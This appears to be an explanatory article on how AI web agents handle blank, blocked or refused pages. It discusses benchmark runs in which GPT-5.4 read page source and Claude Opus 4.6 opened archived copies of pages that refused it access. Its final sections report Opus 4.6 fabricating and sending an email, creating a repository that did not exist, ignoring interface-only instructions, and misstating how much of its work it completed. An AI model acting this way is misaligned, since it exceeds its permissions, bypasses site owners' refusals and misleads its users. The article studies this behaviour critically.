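# How AI web agents use page source, find-in-page and embedded data when pages fail

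## How AI agents read web pages, and what happens when a page fails

A web agent is a language model that uses websites on someone's behalf. It observes a page, chooses an action such as a click or a typed query, and repeats this until it finishes the task or gives up. People use web agents to search, fill in forms, shop and manage accounts. The software around the model, called the harness, controls what the model sees of each page and which actions it can take.

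Web pages often fail, for example when a script crashes and leaves the screen blank, or when the site blocks the visitor. A person would usually reload the page or go elsewhere, but some agents open the page's source code and look for the missing fact there. In *Odysseys*, a benchmark of long web tasks, Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) saw OpenAI's GPT-5.4 do this in 23 runs without being told to. This can only work if the code contains the fact and the harness gives the model a way to read the code.

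### One page, from server to screen

Suppose an agent has to find out whether a shop has a certain rain jacket in medium. The browser requests the product page from the shop's server. The server answers with a status code (200 means success) and a text in HTML, the markup language of web pages. That text, exactly as the server sent it, is the page source. For an invented jacket, and much shortened, it might look like this:

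```html
<html>
<head>
  <title>Alder Rain Jacket | Northfold</title>
  <script type="application/ld+json">
  {
    "@type": "ProductGroup",
    "name": "Alder Rain Jacket",
    "hasVariant": [
      { "@type": "Product", "size": "S",
        "offers": { "price": "89.00", "priceCurrency": "GBP",
                    "availability": "InStock" } },
      { "@type": "Product", "size": "M",
        "offers": { "price": "89.00", "priceCurrency": "GBP",
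                    "availability": "OutOfStock" } }
    ]
  }
  </script>
</head>
<body>
  <div id="product"></div>
  <script src="product.js"></script>
</body>
</html>
```

The browser reads this text from top to bottom and builds the DOM (document object model), a live tree of the page's headings, buttons and other elements. When it reaches an ordinary script such as `product.js`, it stops to download and run the script before reading on. If a script is marked "async" or "defer", the browser keeps reading while it downloads the script, according to WHATWG's *4.12 Scripting*, the part of the HTML standard that governs scripts.

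Scripts can change the DOM. Here `product.js` requests the current stock from the server and fills the empty `div` with a photograph, the price and two size buttons. The button for medium is greyed out and marked "Sold out". The browser then draws the result on the screen. The whole process, from HTML text to visible page, is called rendering.

The `div` now holds a photograph, a price and two buttons in the DOM, but it is still empty in the page source, which scripts don't change.

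The block near the top of the source is JSON-LD, a format for structured data, which presents facts as labelled values so that a program can read them without interpreting the layout. Sites add it mainly for search engines, which use it to show extras such as product details in their results. The labels come from a shared vocabulary, Schema.org, and a real block would open with a line naming it. This block lists size M as `OutOfStock`, which is the answer the agent needs.

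The JSON-LD block is in the page source and the DOM, but visitors don't see it on the screen. It sits inside a script element whose type, `application/ld+json`, is not one that the browser can run. MDN's *&lt;script type&gt; HTML attribute* classifies any such element as a "data block", which the browser leaves unprocessed. The browser doesn't display the block as text either. In the WHATWG standard, a script element "does not represent content for the user", and the default style sheet that W3C (2011) drafted for browsers sets it to `display: none`.

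Many sites carry such blocks. In the 2025 Web Almanac, HTTP Archive (2025) reports that its July 2025 crawl found JSON-LD on 43% of home pages, 39% of desktop inner pages and 37% of mobile inner pages. The format is spreading. HTTP Archive's *Structured data* (2024) put it at 34% of pages in 2022 and 41% in 2024. W3Techs (2026), which counts websites rather than pages, found it on 53.3% of all sites on 8 April 2026, and on 60.2% of the thousand highest-ranked.

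These figures somewhat overstate the agent's chances. The most common Schema.org type in the HTTP Archive data is `WebSite`, which describes the site as a whole, and on inner pages it is `ListItem`, an entry in a list. Neither would help an agent find out whether the jacket comes in medium. But only 2% of the crawled pages add structured data by script, so when a site has any, it is nearly always in the page source.

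### What the agent receives

How much of a page reaches the model depends on the harness. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides browser agents into those that observe screenshots, those that observe structured text, and those that observe both.

With a screenshot harness, the model gets a picture of the browser window, including the photograph, the price and the grey button. It acts much as a person would, by clicking at screen coordinates and pressing keys. Clicking accurately is a weak point. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), an account of running a commercial browser agent, describes vision models that repeatedly miss the 24-pixel day cells of a calendar. Some harnesses therefore draw a number on every clickable element, and the model replies "click 5". The JSON-LD is not in the picture, but a model with a keyboard and a complete browser can fetch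 it without a purpose-built tool.

Text harnesses work from the DOM. Sending all of it is rarely practical, since a single text field in one of Vardanyan's examples took more than 100 lines of HTML. Many harnesses send the accessibility tree instead, an outline of the page that browsers maintain for screen readers, in which the same field took up two entries. The jacket page would come out roughly as follows:

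```text
ref=11 heading "Alder Rain Jacket" level="1"
ref=14 button "Size S"
ref=15 button "Size M, sold out" disabled
ref=16 button "Add to basket"
```

The model would choose the small size with a call such as `click({ref: 14})`. The outline leaves out the JSON-LD because screen readers don't use it. To read it, the model needs an action that opens an arbitrary address or one that runs code. Jiang and colleagues note that some harnesses let the model run its own JavaScript in the page, and such code can read any DOM element, whether or not the browser displays it.

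Google Sheets, Figma and Canva draw most of their interface on a canvas, a single drawing surface whose contents appear in neither the DOM nor the accessibility tree. Some sites also leave buttons unlabelled in the accessibility tree, and the tree may not show that an open dialog covers the controls behind it. Because of gaps like these, Vardanyan's agent combines the tree with occasional screenshots.

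AI search services usually don't use a browser window. Instead, a program called a fetcher downloads the page, converts it to text and passes the text to the model. The model can request another address, but it cannot click or press keys. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) planted codes that only a working script could reveal. The fetchers of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI returned none of them. From the jacket page, such a service would get little beyond the title. The fetcher would download the JSON-LD, which contains the answer, but the model would not receive it and could not request it, because these fetchers also seem to drop script blocks before passing the text on.

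### Opening the source and searching it

An agent with a real browser can use view-source, a command that shows the page source as plain text in a new tab. In Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome, it can do this by pressing Ctrl+U or typing `view-source:` before the page's address. According to text/plain's *View-Source* (2021), a blog post by a Microsoft employee who has patched the feature, Chromium removes the prefix, loads the remaining address, and puts the HTML through a simpler parser that does little more than colour the tags. Since 2016, sites have been unable to link to view-source addresses, so an agent has to use the keyboard or the right-click menu to open one. Firefox has the same shortcut, and according to Mozilla's *View Source*, a view-source address ending in `#line100` opens the source at line 100.

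The source tab is easy to confuse with the Elements panel in the browser's developer tools, which shows the live DOM. On the working jacket page, the Elements panel would contain the "Sold out" button, while view-source would still show an empty `div`. A reader commented under the text/plain post that Chromium may request the page again when someone views its source. If so, the agent reads a second copy, perhaps fetched a few minutes after the one that failed.

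Real page source is also long. The median home page that Chen and colleagues measured was 158 kilobytes, which fills many screens for an agent that reads by screenshot. This makes find-in-page useful. It is the browser's search for an exact string in the open page, normally opened with Ctrl+F. The browser gathers the page's text, searches it, highlights the matches and lets the user step through them.

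On the rendered jacket page, a search for `OutOfStock` finds nothing, because the browser searches only the text it displays and the JSON-LD isn't displayed. The view-source tab displays the code, so the same search finds the right line there. The agent has to guess the right string, though, because the button's wording, "Sold out", doesn't appear in this source.

An empty find-in-page result is generally weak evidence that a site lacks the text. The text/plain blog post *Browser Features* (2024) lists common reasons why the search misses text that is there. The site may split an article over several pages, or load the lower part of a page only when the user scrolls to it. In Google Docs, which draws on a canvas, the search can miss even bold words in the middle of the screen. W3C adds that most browsers cannot match a phrase that runs from one paragraph or list item into the next.

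### Where pages fail

An agent that knows these commands has the best chance of recovering the information when the failure is a script error. The full HTML has arrived, but `product.js` crashes and the `div` stays empty. The screen is white, but the JSON-LD is still in the source. Some sites also keep the product details in a separate data block, which the script should have copied into the page, and that block survives the crash too. Ordinary text often does as well. HTTP Archive counted 340 words in the HTML of the median desktop home page before any script had run, and 413 visible words afterwards.

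Content that loads late can look the same in a screenshot as content that failed to load, but the agent has only looked too early, and the simplest remedy is to wait and look again. Late content can also cause harm if it appears after the agent has decided what to do. Jiang and colleagues show an advertisement on the Forbes home page that loads after the article links and partly covers them, so that a click meant for a link opens the advertiser's site. The page source contains only what the server put into the original HTML, so it includes the JSON-LD from the start but never the stock figure that `product.js` requests separately.

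When a server returns an error, such as status 500, the response contains an error message instead of the page, so reading its source doesn't help the agent. The agent can try again or look for another copy. Chen and colleagues deliberately served errors and counted the requests that followed. After a 500, OpenAI's fetcher sent three to eight requests in all, while Anthropic's sent only one. xAI's sent five to seven at once, which is close to what it does with healthy pages. Some services also keep reporting a page as broken after it has been repaired. In tests with other error codes (403, 404 and 503), Anthropic's fetcher did this without requesting the page again for as long as the test ran, up to about 11 hours.

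A refusal, typically status 403, leaves just as little in the source, although the server has the page. View-source doesn't normally help, because the request comes from the same browser and gets the same response. A different client may succeed. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (Zhang, 2026) tested 7,293 pages in October 2026 with a plain download program that runs no scripts. Servers refused 21.5% of them with a 401, 403 or 429, but an automated Chromium browser got a 200 for 43.5% of the refused pages. About two thirds of the sample were sources cited in a set of expert answers, and servers refused these more often than pages from the 10,000 most popular sites, where the refusal rate was 17.1%.

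The last kind of failure is harder for software to notice because the server reports success but sends a page without its main content. Of the pages that Zhang's download program received with a 200 (success) status code, 20.9% lacked their main content. A language model assigned these labels and was somewhat too strict: on the part of the data that Zhang had reviewed, the estimate fell from 25.5% to 20.0%. Some of these pages were bot checks or block notices, and others were error pages or the site's home page instead of the page requested. The source of such pages doesn't contain the fact the agent is looking for.

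Among popular sites the largest group consisted of shells and pages with only part of their content. A shell is HTML that contains a frame for the page and leaves the rest to scripts. Take the JSON-LD block out of the jacket page and a shell is what remains:

```html
<body>
  <div id="product"></div>
  <script src="product.js"></script>
</body>
```

In a working browser, this page looks the same as before. The script sends further requests, the server replies with the name, price and sizes, and the script writes them into the DOM. View-source doesn't show those replies because they are separate from the HTML. If the script crashes, the screen is empty, and an agent that opens the source finds an empty `div` there too. A fetcher that doesn't run scripts gets an empty page even when the site is working.

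Zhang fetched the same addresses with a browser and by plain download. Among pages where the browser obtained the main content, the plain download was unusable for 11.4%, so rendering is usually the better choice, though it is slower. The median page took 19.7 seconds in the browser and 1.6 seconds by plain download. Among pages where the plain download had the content, the browser failed to get it for 6.5%. That figure is the closest thing to a measure of how often the source holds text that the rendered page lacks. It probably overstates how often view-source would recover running text, because in some of those cases the site had blocked the browser, and view-source in that browser would have been blocked too. The figure also leaves out JSON-LD, since Zhang compared only visible text.

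## GPT-5.4 reads product data from the source of blank pages

Jang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published the Odysseys benchmark in April 2026. They did not design it to study broken pages. They report that GPT-5.4 opens the source of product pages that fail to display, and their evidence is a short description, a count of 23 runs and one illustrated example from a shoe shop.

### The Odysseys test

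To base the tasks on real browsing, the researchers recruited 248 people in the US and the UK, who labeled sessions in their own Chrome history with what they had been trying to do. Of the 2,380 sessions, 696 passed screening. GPT-5.4 joined related sessions into 90 longer tasks and expanded single sessions into another 80 hard ones, which people then reviewed. The researchers wrote the remaining 30 tasks themselves.

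The 200 tasks read like messages to an assistant and average 272 words. One is to plan a summer trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, with a game, a hotel and a place to eat at each stop. Jang and colleagues rate 45 tasks as easy, 46 as medium and 109 as hard. Shopping comes up in 43 of the 200 tasks.

Each run started on Google in a Chrome window, inside an Ubuntu virtual machine (a simulated computer). The websites were live, so pages could break or block the agent as they do in ordinary use. The agent received screenshots and responded with clicks and keystrokes. It had no special tool for reading HTML, but it could use all of Chrome, including view-source and find-in-page. Each run had at most 100 steps, and each step was one call to the model.

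An LLM judge then checked the run against a list of criteria, about six per task. Of the eight models tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best, meeting every criterion on 44.5% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 came second with 33.5%. With credit for partly completed tasks, their scores were 68.9% and 55.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fully completed 31.0% of the tasks, GPT-5.4-mini 10.5%, and the four open-weight models between 1.0% and 13.5%. Almost all the models did poorly on the 109 hard tasks, of which GPT-5.4 completed 4.

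The step limit explains many of these failures. When Jang and colleagues let Opus 4.6 take 200 steps instead of 100, it fully completed 76.5% of the tasks. An agent with 100 steps has few to spare for a page that won't load.

### A blank page at a shoe shop

In the illustrated run, the user is putting together an evening outfit to order in the US. The agent has to find a green dress on the clothing brand Theory's site, then matching women's shoes in size 9.5 on any shoe site. It also has to check whether ooShirts, a custom T-shirt printer, takes orders with no minimum quantity. The user wants the dress and shoe pages left open in separate tabs to compare side by side. GPT-5.4 finished in 74 steps, and the judge passed it on all four criteria.

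The agent had found the dress by step 7. For the shoes, it went to a product page on margauxny.com, which loaded blank because its JavaScript failed. An earlier version of Jang and colleagues' paper includes a readable timeline of the run, which shows the agent reading the page source at about step 36 and finishing the shoe search at step 42. The agent's note at step 36 begins "Exploring accessible product pages", so it may already have tried other product pages.

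A page can look blank even though its HTML has arrived, and GPT-5.4 had to act on that possibility to get any further. The source would show whether the product page's HTML had arrived, since a blocked browser usually gets a short notice instead. Jang and colleagues don't say why the scripts failed. The shop presumably works for ordinary customers, so the cause may have been the test's browser or how the site handles visitors it flags as bots.

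The agent typed `view-source:` and the product's address into the address bar. The address was already in the tab, but the page was blank and the user's request doesn't mention source code, so GPT-5.4 must have known the command from its training. This doesn't show whether OpenAI trained the model to use it in this situation.

The new tab showed the HTML, but the agent could see only what fit in one screenshot at a time. If a screenshot shows 50 lines and the source has 3,000, scrolling through all of it would take 60 screenshots, which is more than half of the run at one screenshot per step. Sites also often put a whole JSON-LD block on a single line, which can extend far past the right edge of the window. Searching with Ctrl+F takes the agent straight to a match.

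GPT-5.4 searched for `variants`, `InStock`, `40.5` and `US 9.5`. Jang and colleagues don't print the data that it found, but an invented block can show what each search might do:

```json
"hasVariant": [
  { "@type": "Product", "sku": "EVE-400", "size": "40.0 (US 9.5)",
    "offers": { "price": "265.00", "availability": "InStock",
                "url": "/products/eve?variant=4071" } },
  { "@type": "Product", "sku": "EVE-405", "size": "40.5 (US 10)",
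    "offers": { "price": "265.00", "availability": "OutOfStock",
                "url": "/products/eve?variant=4072" } }
]
```

A variant is one version of a product, such as a shoe in one size and colour. Shop software often lists these under the name `variants`, so that is a sensible first search term. It would miss this block, which uses the Schema.org name `hasVariant`. A search for `InStock` would find a match here, but the label applies to only one size, and the agent has to read the surrounding text to see which.

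The last two searches were about the size. The user was ordering in the US, so 9.5 had to be a US size, but the shop's data also used European sizes. Conversion charts differ between brands, and some put a women's 9.5 at EU 40.5. GPT-5.4 probably started from one of those conversions, since it searched for `40.5`. The shop's data listed US 9.5 as EU 40.0. If the agent had relied on the first conversion, it would have looked up the wrong shoe, which in the invented block is a size 10 and sold out.

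With the size settled, the agent confirmed that the matching SKU (the shop's stock code for one variant) was in stock. It then built a web address for that variant. Many shops select the size through a number at the end of the address, like `?variant=4071` in the example, so an agent that knows this pattern can give the user a link with the right size selected.

The source could not fully replace the page, because the user wanted to look at the dress and the shoes side by side and the shoe page never rendered. The judge still passed the run on a criterion that includes leaving both product pages open. Jang and colleagues don't explain how the agent decided that the shoes matched the dress. It may have seen a photograph in the search results or gone by the name of the colour.

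In their ethics statement, Jang and colleagues cite reading page source and retrieving archived copies as examples of agents using browser functions in unintended ways. They warn that capable agents could get around websites' access controls, and they advise developers to make agents respect terms of service and robots.txt, the file that lists what automated visitors may fetch from a site. Reading page source is a weak example of that danger because, in the shoe run, the agent read HTML that the shop sends to any browser that requests the page, and it didn't bypass a login or a block.

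### Pasting a table as encoded text

Jang and colleagues also saw GPT-5.4 fill in spreadsheets in an unusual way in 8 runs. In their example, the user wants a spreadsheet of exactly ten New York surgeons who repair knee ligaments, with each surgeon's name, hospital and specialty, a confirming note, and a link to the official profile.

That makes 50 cells, and filling them one by one takes a lot of clicking and typing. A spreadsheet will accept the whole table in one paste if the text on the clipboard has a tab character between columns and a line break between rows. These invisible characters are easy to lose when a model writes them into a program. GPT-5.4 therefore wrote the table in base64, an encoding that represents any data with 64 ordinary characters, mostly letters and digits. For a table of two sizes and their prices, such an action might look like this:

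```python
import base64, pyperclip, pyautogui
_text = base64.b64decode("Uwk4OQpNCTg5").decode()
pyperclip.copy(_text)
pyautogui.hotkey('ctrl', 'v')
```

The string `Uwk4OQpNCTg5` encodes two rows, "S, tab, 89" and "M, tab, 89". The program decodes it, copies the result to the clipboard and presses Ctrl+V. The model only has to click the cell where the table begins.

In the surgeon run, the agent did the paste at step 76 of 93 and used some of the remaining steps to adjust the columns and save the file. The judge passed the run on all six criteria.

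Both techniques work with exact text instead of the screen, which avoids most of the small mistakes that are easy to make when reading a small size label from a picture or typing into 50 separate cells. They also depend on technical conventions that most online shoppers and spreadsheet users never need to learn. The user can check and correct the pasted table in the spreadsheet. But the shoe size and stock status came from code the user never saw, and the user couldn't check them against the shop's page because it was blank.

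### How often it happened

Jang and colleagues don't say how many runs they searched to find the 23. If GPT-5.4 did each of the 200 tasks once, the share is 11.5%. But the 23 runs probably come from the 120 tasks in an earlier version of the paper, which would make the share about 19%. That version already gives the same counts of 23 and 8, as well as the same counts for opening links with the middle mouse button, which Opus 4.6 did 131 times and GPT-5.4 did 7 times. Those numbers would almost certainly have grown if the researchers had counted again after adding 80 hard tasks.

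That number is surprisingly high. Only 25 of the first 120 tasks were in e-commerce and shopping, and Jang and colleagues describe the behaviour as a response to product pages that fail to render. If that description is exact, GPT-5.4 ran into such a page in almost every shopping task. Product pages may have failed that often in the test's browser, and tasks in other categories, such as food or electronics, can also involve product pages. The count may also include runs in which the agent opened the source of another kind of page, or of a page that worked.

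Jang and colleagues don't report how many blank pages GPT-5.4 encountered, so we can't tell how dependably it reads the source when a page is blank. Reading the source in 23 of 25 runs with blank pages would make this its normal response, but 23 of 100 would mean it usually did something else, such as reloading the page or choosing another shop.

They also don't report how many of the 23 runs succeeded, or whether anyone compared the extracted facts with a working copy of the page. A high score wouldn't show that all the facts were correct. The criterion for the shoes requires a matching pair in size 9.5, with its name and price, but doesn't cover stock, so GPT-5.4 could have misread the stock status and still scored 100%.

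There is no count for the other seven models either, though all of them had the same browser and could have opened the source. Jang and colleagues attribute this habit to GPT-5.4 and different ones to Opus 4.6, such as opening archived copies of pages that a site blocks. They don't say whether they searched the other models' runs for view-source addresses, which would be easy because the prefix appears in the record of what the agent typed.

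They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to flag potentially interesting moments in the runs and draft descriptions, which they then reviewed and edited. A search for interesting moments is likely to find clever successes more often than dull failures. The descriptions may also contain small errors. According to a label in the earlier version's surgeon example, the agent pasted its table into CryptPad, an online office suite. But the agent's notes a few steps later are about saving a file to the desktop and choosing a file format, which sounds more like LibreOffice, the office program that some models used in the virtual machine.

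Jang and colleagues describe one technical shortcut that went wrong. In a task about clinical trials, Opus 4.6 opened seven or eight pages on ClinicalTrials.gov, then switched to downloading the records with Python through the site's API. It never filled in the document the user had asked for, and it failed all seven criteria. Some of GPT-5.4's 23 runs may have ended similarly.

The study shows that GPT-5.4 could read product data from the source of a blank page, and that it did similar things many times without being instructed to. It doesn't give a success rate or show that GPT-5.4 does this more than other models.

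### The influence of the harness

Each model ran with its own recommended settings, so the agents differed in more than the model. GPT-5.4 controlled the mouse and keyboard by writing short pieces of Python. The base64 technique depends on this ability to run code, which is needed to decode the string, but reading a page's source takes only a typed address and a keyboard shortcut. Still, a model that already writes code at every step may be more likely to treat a web page as code.

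GPT-5.4 could also do more in a single step. On Odysseys, it sent an average of 2.03 actions per step and once sent 24, while Opus 4.6 always sent one. GPT-5.4 could press Ctrl+F, type `InStock` and press Enter in one step, while Opus would need three. Opening the source and trying four search strings might take GPT-5.4 five steps and Opus about fifteen, out of 100. GPT-5.4 also often combined several low-level operations in one step in *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark of desktop software.

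There is some evidence that the preference for code extends beyond one model and one harness. *CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from the desktop benchmark OSWorld 2.0 that recent frontier models increasingly choose programmatic actions even when the harness is designed for mouse and keyboard use. To separate the model's influence on source-reading from the harness's, someone would have to run the same model in different harnesses and count how often it opens the source.

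Researchers have since run GPT-5.4 on Odysseys in other harnesses, although they measured scores and didn't count how often the model read page source. In *Webwright*, Lu, Xu and colleagues gave the model only a terminal, a window for text commands, so it had to write scripts to start and control a browser. GPT-5.4 fully completed 60.1% of the tasks this way, compared with 33.5% in the original test. In October 2026, another terminal harness, CUAWright, raised this to 77.5%, and the newer GPT-5.5 reached 88.0%. About four fifths of the improvement on the original result came from the hard tasks.

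| Tasks fully completed (%) | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, screenshots | 97.8 | 71.7 | 11.0 | 44.5 |
| GPT-5.4, screenshots | 80.0 | 58.7 | 3.7 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5.4, CUAWright | 95.6 | 78.3 | 69.7 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.5, CUAWright | 93.3 | 89.1 | 85.3 | 88.0 |

In a terminal harness, reading the HTML is a normal way for an agent to inspect a page. A script can load the page, wait for late content, look up any element in the DOM and print it as text, and screenshots are optional. If the shoe page came up blank, a script could extract the JSON-LD block directly. The agent would still have to know what to look for, because CUAWright cuts off each output at 24,000 characters in its web tests, and the source of a typical home page is more than six times as long.

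Access to the HTML does not explain the whole improvement. A script can carry out dozens of actions in one step, which is a large advantage when steps are limited. Opus 4.6 gained 32 points in the screenshot harness just from having 200 steps instead of 100. Terminal agents can also keep notes in files. When Lu and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol, in the CUAWright harness, not to change files by command, its average score on OSWorld 2.0 fell from 67.9% to 55.5%. The models have also improved. In the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026), a model with only 27 billion parameters fully completes 66.3% of the Odysseys tasks, 21.8 points more than Opus 4.6 did in the original test.

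## Claude Opus 4.6 rules pages out by searching them and opens archived copies of refused ones

In the Odysseys runs, Claude Opus 4.6 used find-in-page to decide whether a page was worth reading. When a site refused it access, it sometimes opened an old copy of the page in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved web pages. Jang and colleagues illustrate each behavior with one run and don't count how often either occurred.

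### A search for "Chromebook"

In the first run, the user was thinking of switching to a Chromebook and wanted to know whether their usual tools would work on it. Among other things, they asked for the official page on installing the Brave browser on a Chromebook. Opus opened brave.com/linux, pressed Ctrl+F and typed "Chromebook". The search box showed 0/0 matches, and Opus moved on without scrolling through the page.

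Jang and colleagues count this habit among the model's strengths, and it addresses Opus's most common failure, which was researching for too long. Opus used all 100 steps on 39% of the tasks, and in 6 of its 12 zero-score runs it was still gathering information when the steps ran out. A search takes two or three steps however long the page is, so an agent that discards useless pages this way has more steps left for the rest of the task.

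But the empty search had apparently misled Opus for a while, because this page was useful. Chromebooks can run Linux programs, and Brave's Linux instructions are one way to install the desktop browser on them. On Brave's community forum, a reply to FlashGMJ's *Installing Brave Browser on Chrome OS with Linux* links to brave.com/linux, which the person replying thought might be the best answer because it came from Brave itself. Opus seems to have eventually reached the same conclusion. A note that appears to come from later in the run describes brave.com/linux as the official installation page, and the judge passed the run on all seven criteria, including the one for Brave's Chromebook link.

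### How much a missing match should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how far an empty search should lower the agent's confidence in a page:

```text
odds that the page is relevant, after the search
  = odds before the search
    × P(no match | relevant) / P(no match | irrelevant)
```

Here P(no match | relevant) is the probability that a search finds nothing on a page that does contain what the user needs. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the agent initially gives the page a 50% chance of being relevant, or odds of 1 to 1. If the whole text has loaded and uses the user's word, a search of a relevant page finds nothing only 5% of the time. A search of an irrelevant page finds nothing 90% of the time, since the other 10% of irrelevant pages mention Chromebooks in passing, perhaps in a menu. The odds fall to 0.05/0.90,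 or 1 to 18, a probability of about 5%, so it is sensible to leave the page.

The probability that the page is relevant falls much less if searches often miss relevant pages. If 30% of relevant pages load their main text only after the agent has searched, the search misses all of those and 5% of the rest, or 33.5% in total, and the probability falls only to 27%. The table repeats the calculation for other problems, keeping the figure for irrelevant pages at 90%.

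| Invented assumption about relevant pages | Searches that find no match | Chance the page is relevant after no match |
|---|---|---|
| Text has loaded and uses the word | 5% | 5% |
| 20% have the word only in an image | 24% | 21% |
| 30% load the text too late | 33.5% | 27% |
| 60% use another word, such as "ChromeOS" | 62% | 41% |
| All three problems, independently | 79% | 47% |

In the last row, the agent has learned almost nothing from the search. If the text might load late, the agent can wait and search again. If the word might be in an image, it can scroll down and look, since Opus receives screenshots. If the page might use a synonym, it can search for that too. If three quarters of the relevant pages that lack "Chromebook" contain "ChromeOS", an empty search for "ChromeOS" lowers the probability that the page is relevant from 41% to about 15%.

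The meaning of an empty search also depends on how likely the page seemed to be relevant beforehand. Opus typed the address of Brave's Linux page itself, so it presumably had some reason to expect the answer there. If the page started with an 80% chance of being relevant, an empty search would lower that only to 73%, given the synonym problem in the table, so the agent should stay and read a little.

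### When the user's words are never on the page

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Needle in the Web*, tested agents on an extreme version of the synonym problem. They built 663 search tasks from articles on seven websites. For each task, a language model replaced the names and other specifics in three claims from an article with vague expressions such as "someone". The agent had to find a page that mentions all three claims. For example, a reader who half remembers an article about proteins from a rhino fossil might ask for one about scientists extracting proteins from some ancient material. Searching that article for "ancient material" could easily find nothing.

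One of the agents, the open-source CognitiveKernel-Pro, can run Python and often used it to check whether a page contained the exact words of the description. Wang and colleagues report that these checks always failed and led the agent to reject correct pages. It solved 12.4% of the tasks, while the other five systems solved between 30% and 33%. Relevant and irrelevant pages alike produced no match, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule was close to 1, and a failed search should not have changed the agent's estimate of whether a page was relevant.

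Wang and colleagues attribute the low score partly to this habit, which is plausible. CognitiveKernel-Pro also often received empty pages or error messages, but so did the two other open-source agents, which both scored above 30%. However, the three agents use different models, and Wang and colleagues don't report a run of CognitiveKernel-Pro without the exact matching.

Most people's requests are easier than this, because a user who asks about Chromebooks will often use the same word as the page. Exact search is most reliable for strings with few alternatives, such as a surname or a stock code. It is also safer for finding something than for ruling a page out. GPT-5.4 just had to search again when a term found nothing in the shoe shop's source, whereas Opus gave up Brave's page when it got no match.

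### Class schedules from June 2024

The second run is about yoga in Fresno, California. The user wanted to combine classes at a local studio with a session at home. Opus had to find a specific detail on Coil Yoga's classes page, then the next three classes at another studio, Tower Yoga Fresno, with their start times, so the user could see what would fit into their week. Both studios' websites returned a 403 error to the agent.

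Opus went to `https://web.archive.org/web/2024/https://coilyoga.com/classes/`. Opening an address of this form loads the Wayback Machine's copy of the page from around a given date, in this case a year. Opus did the same for Tower Yoga. The copies were from June 2024 and contained the full class schedule. The run took 50 steps, and the judge passed it on all five criteria.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the schedule was more than a year and a half old. It is probably still a fair guide to what kinds of yoga a studio teaches and whether beginners are welcome, but it is a poor guide to the next three classes. A weekly timetable can stay the same for years, but teachers leave and studios change their hours. If each class has a 60% chance of still being at the same time (another invented number), the chance that all three are is only 22%. Opus also chose the year in the address,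 so it could have typed 2026 to ask for a newer copy, if the Wayback Machine had one.

Opus should tell the user the date of the schedule so that they can call the studio before driving there. A user who asked for upcoming classes would otherwise have no reason to doubt the times. Jang and colleagues don't report whether Opus mentioned the date in its final answer. If it left the archived page open, the user could see the date in the Wayback Machine's banner at the top, but might not notice it.

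The perfect score doesn't settle this, because the judge considers one criterion at a time and has instructions to ignore any other implicit requirements. It also has instructions to fail any criterion the agent couldn't meet because a site blocked the agent, so it evidently accepted the archived copies as a way of meeting the criteria, even though they couldn't show what was on that week.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, which describes the model's tests and risks, gives mixed evidence on how openly the model reports such shortcomings. In a sample of conversations that users had rated or automatic filters had flagged, Opus 4.6 misstated how much of a request it had completed more often than Opus 4.5 did. But when Anthropic took conversations in which older models had made such misstatements and had both Opus models answer instead, Opus 4.6 made them less often than Opus 4.5.

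### Broken pages and refused pages

The shoe shop's server sent its page, which came up blank only because the display failed, but the yoga studios' servers returned 403 errors instead of their pages. An agent that tries to get around every failure will sometimes bypass a block that somebody put there on purpose.

The Brave browser makes roughly this distinction for its human users. Since version 1.4, it has offered an archived copy when a page fails to load. Neowin's *Brave browser and Internet Archive team up to revive dead pages* quotes the Internet Archive's list of the 15 status codes that trigger the offer. They include 404 (not found) and many codes for server errors and timeouts, but not 403. The distinction isn't strict, because the list also includes 451, "unavailable for legal reasons", which means someone is withholding the page deliberately.

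Opus also couldn't tell from the 403 status code who had refused the request or why. A newspaper may block automated visitors to protect its subscriptions. A small yoga studio is more likely to have a security filter that came with its web hosting, and the owner might be happy for an agent to read the class times.

Jang and colleagues count opening archived copies among Opus's strengths, but in their ethics statement they also list it as a potential misuse, a way "to bypass access restrictions". The safeguards they recommend would probably not have prevented it. A site's robots.txt applies to requests for pages on that site, and Opus requested the copies from the Internet Archive. The studios' terms of service might restrict automated access to their own sites, but would not obviously cover copies hosted elsewhere. A developer who wants to prevent this behaviour needs an explicit rule about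 what the agent may do after a refusal.

There is a good case for letting the agent open archived copies here. Anyone can use the Wayback Machine, and a person whose browser got a 403 might well do so. The agent was looking up class times for one user. It didn't log in as anybody, and reading the archive put no load on the studios' servers. Site owners can also object to being archived, and SlashGear's *Brave Web Browser Will Link To Wayback Machine On Offline Pages* mentions that some may have asked the archive to remove their sites. But an owner's failure to object is only weak evidence of consent, since many small business owners have probably never heard of the archive.

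The case is much weaker for an agent that collects old copies of thousands of articles that a newspaper now sells, because the newspaper has chosen to charge for them and no single reader would copy that many. For one yoga schedule, the age of the information is a bigger problem than the agent's access to it. The best response would have been to tell the user that both sites had refused the agent, give the archived class times with the date they were archived, and link to the live pages, which would probably open in the user's browser.

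### Over-eager actions in graphical interfaces

Opus 4.6 has also used workarounds that are much harder to defend. For the system card, Anthropic tested what the model does when a task in a graphical interface is impossible. The testers altered simulated computers so that the intended solution could not work and planted an obviously improper shortcut, such as a hidden API endpoint (an address meant for programs) or credentials that would get the model past a login. They recorded whether the model took the shortcut, and whether it showed what Anthropic calls "over-eagerness" by getting around the problem in some other way without asking the user. In some versions of the test, a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) encouraged or discouraged this.

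Opus 4.6 took the planted shortcuts slightly less often than Opus 4.5, but it was over-eager more often than earlier models. Unlike them, it remained over-eager even when the system prompt discouraged this. When asked to forward an email that wasn't in the inbox, it sometimes wrote the email itself with invented information and sent it. When asked to tag an issue in a code repository that didn't exist, it created both the repository and the issue. It also frequently got around broken web interfaces by running JavaScript or using APIs that the site had exposed by accident, despite instructions to use only the graphical interface.

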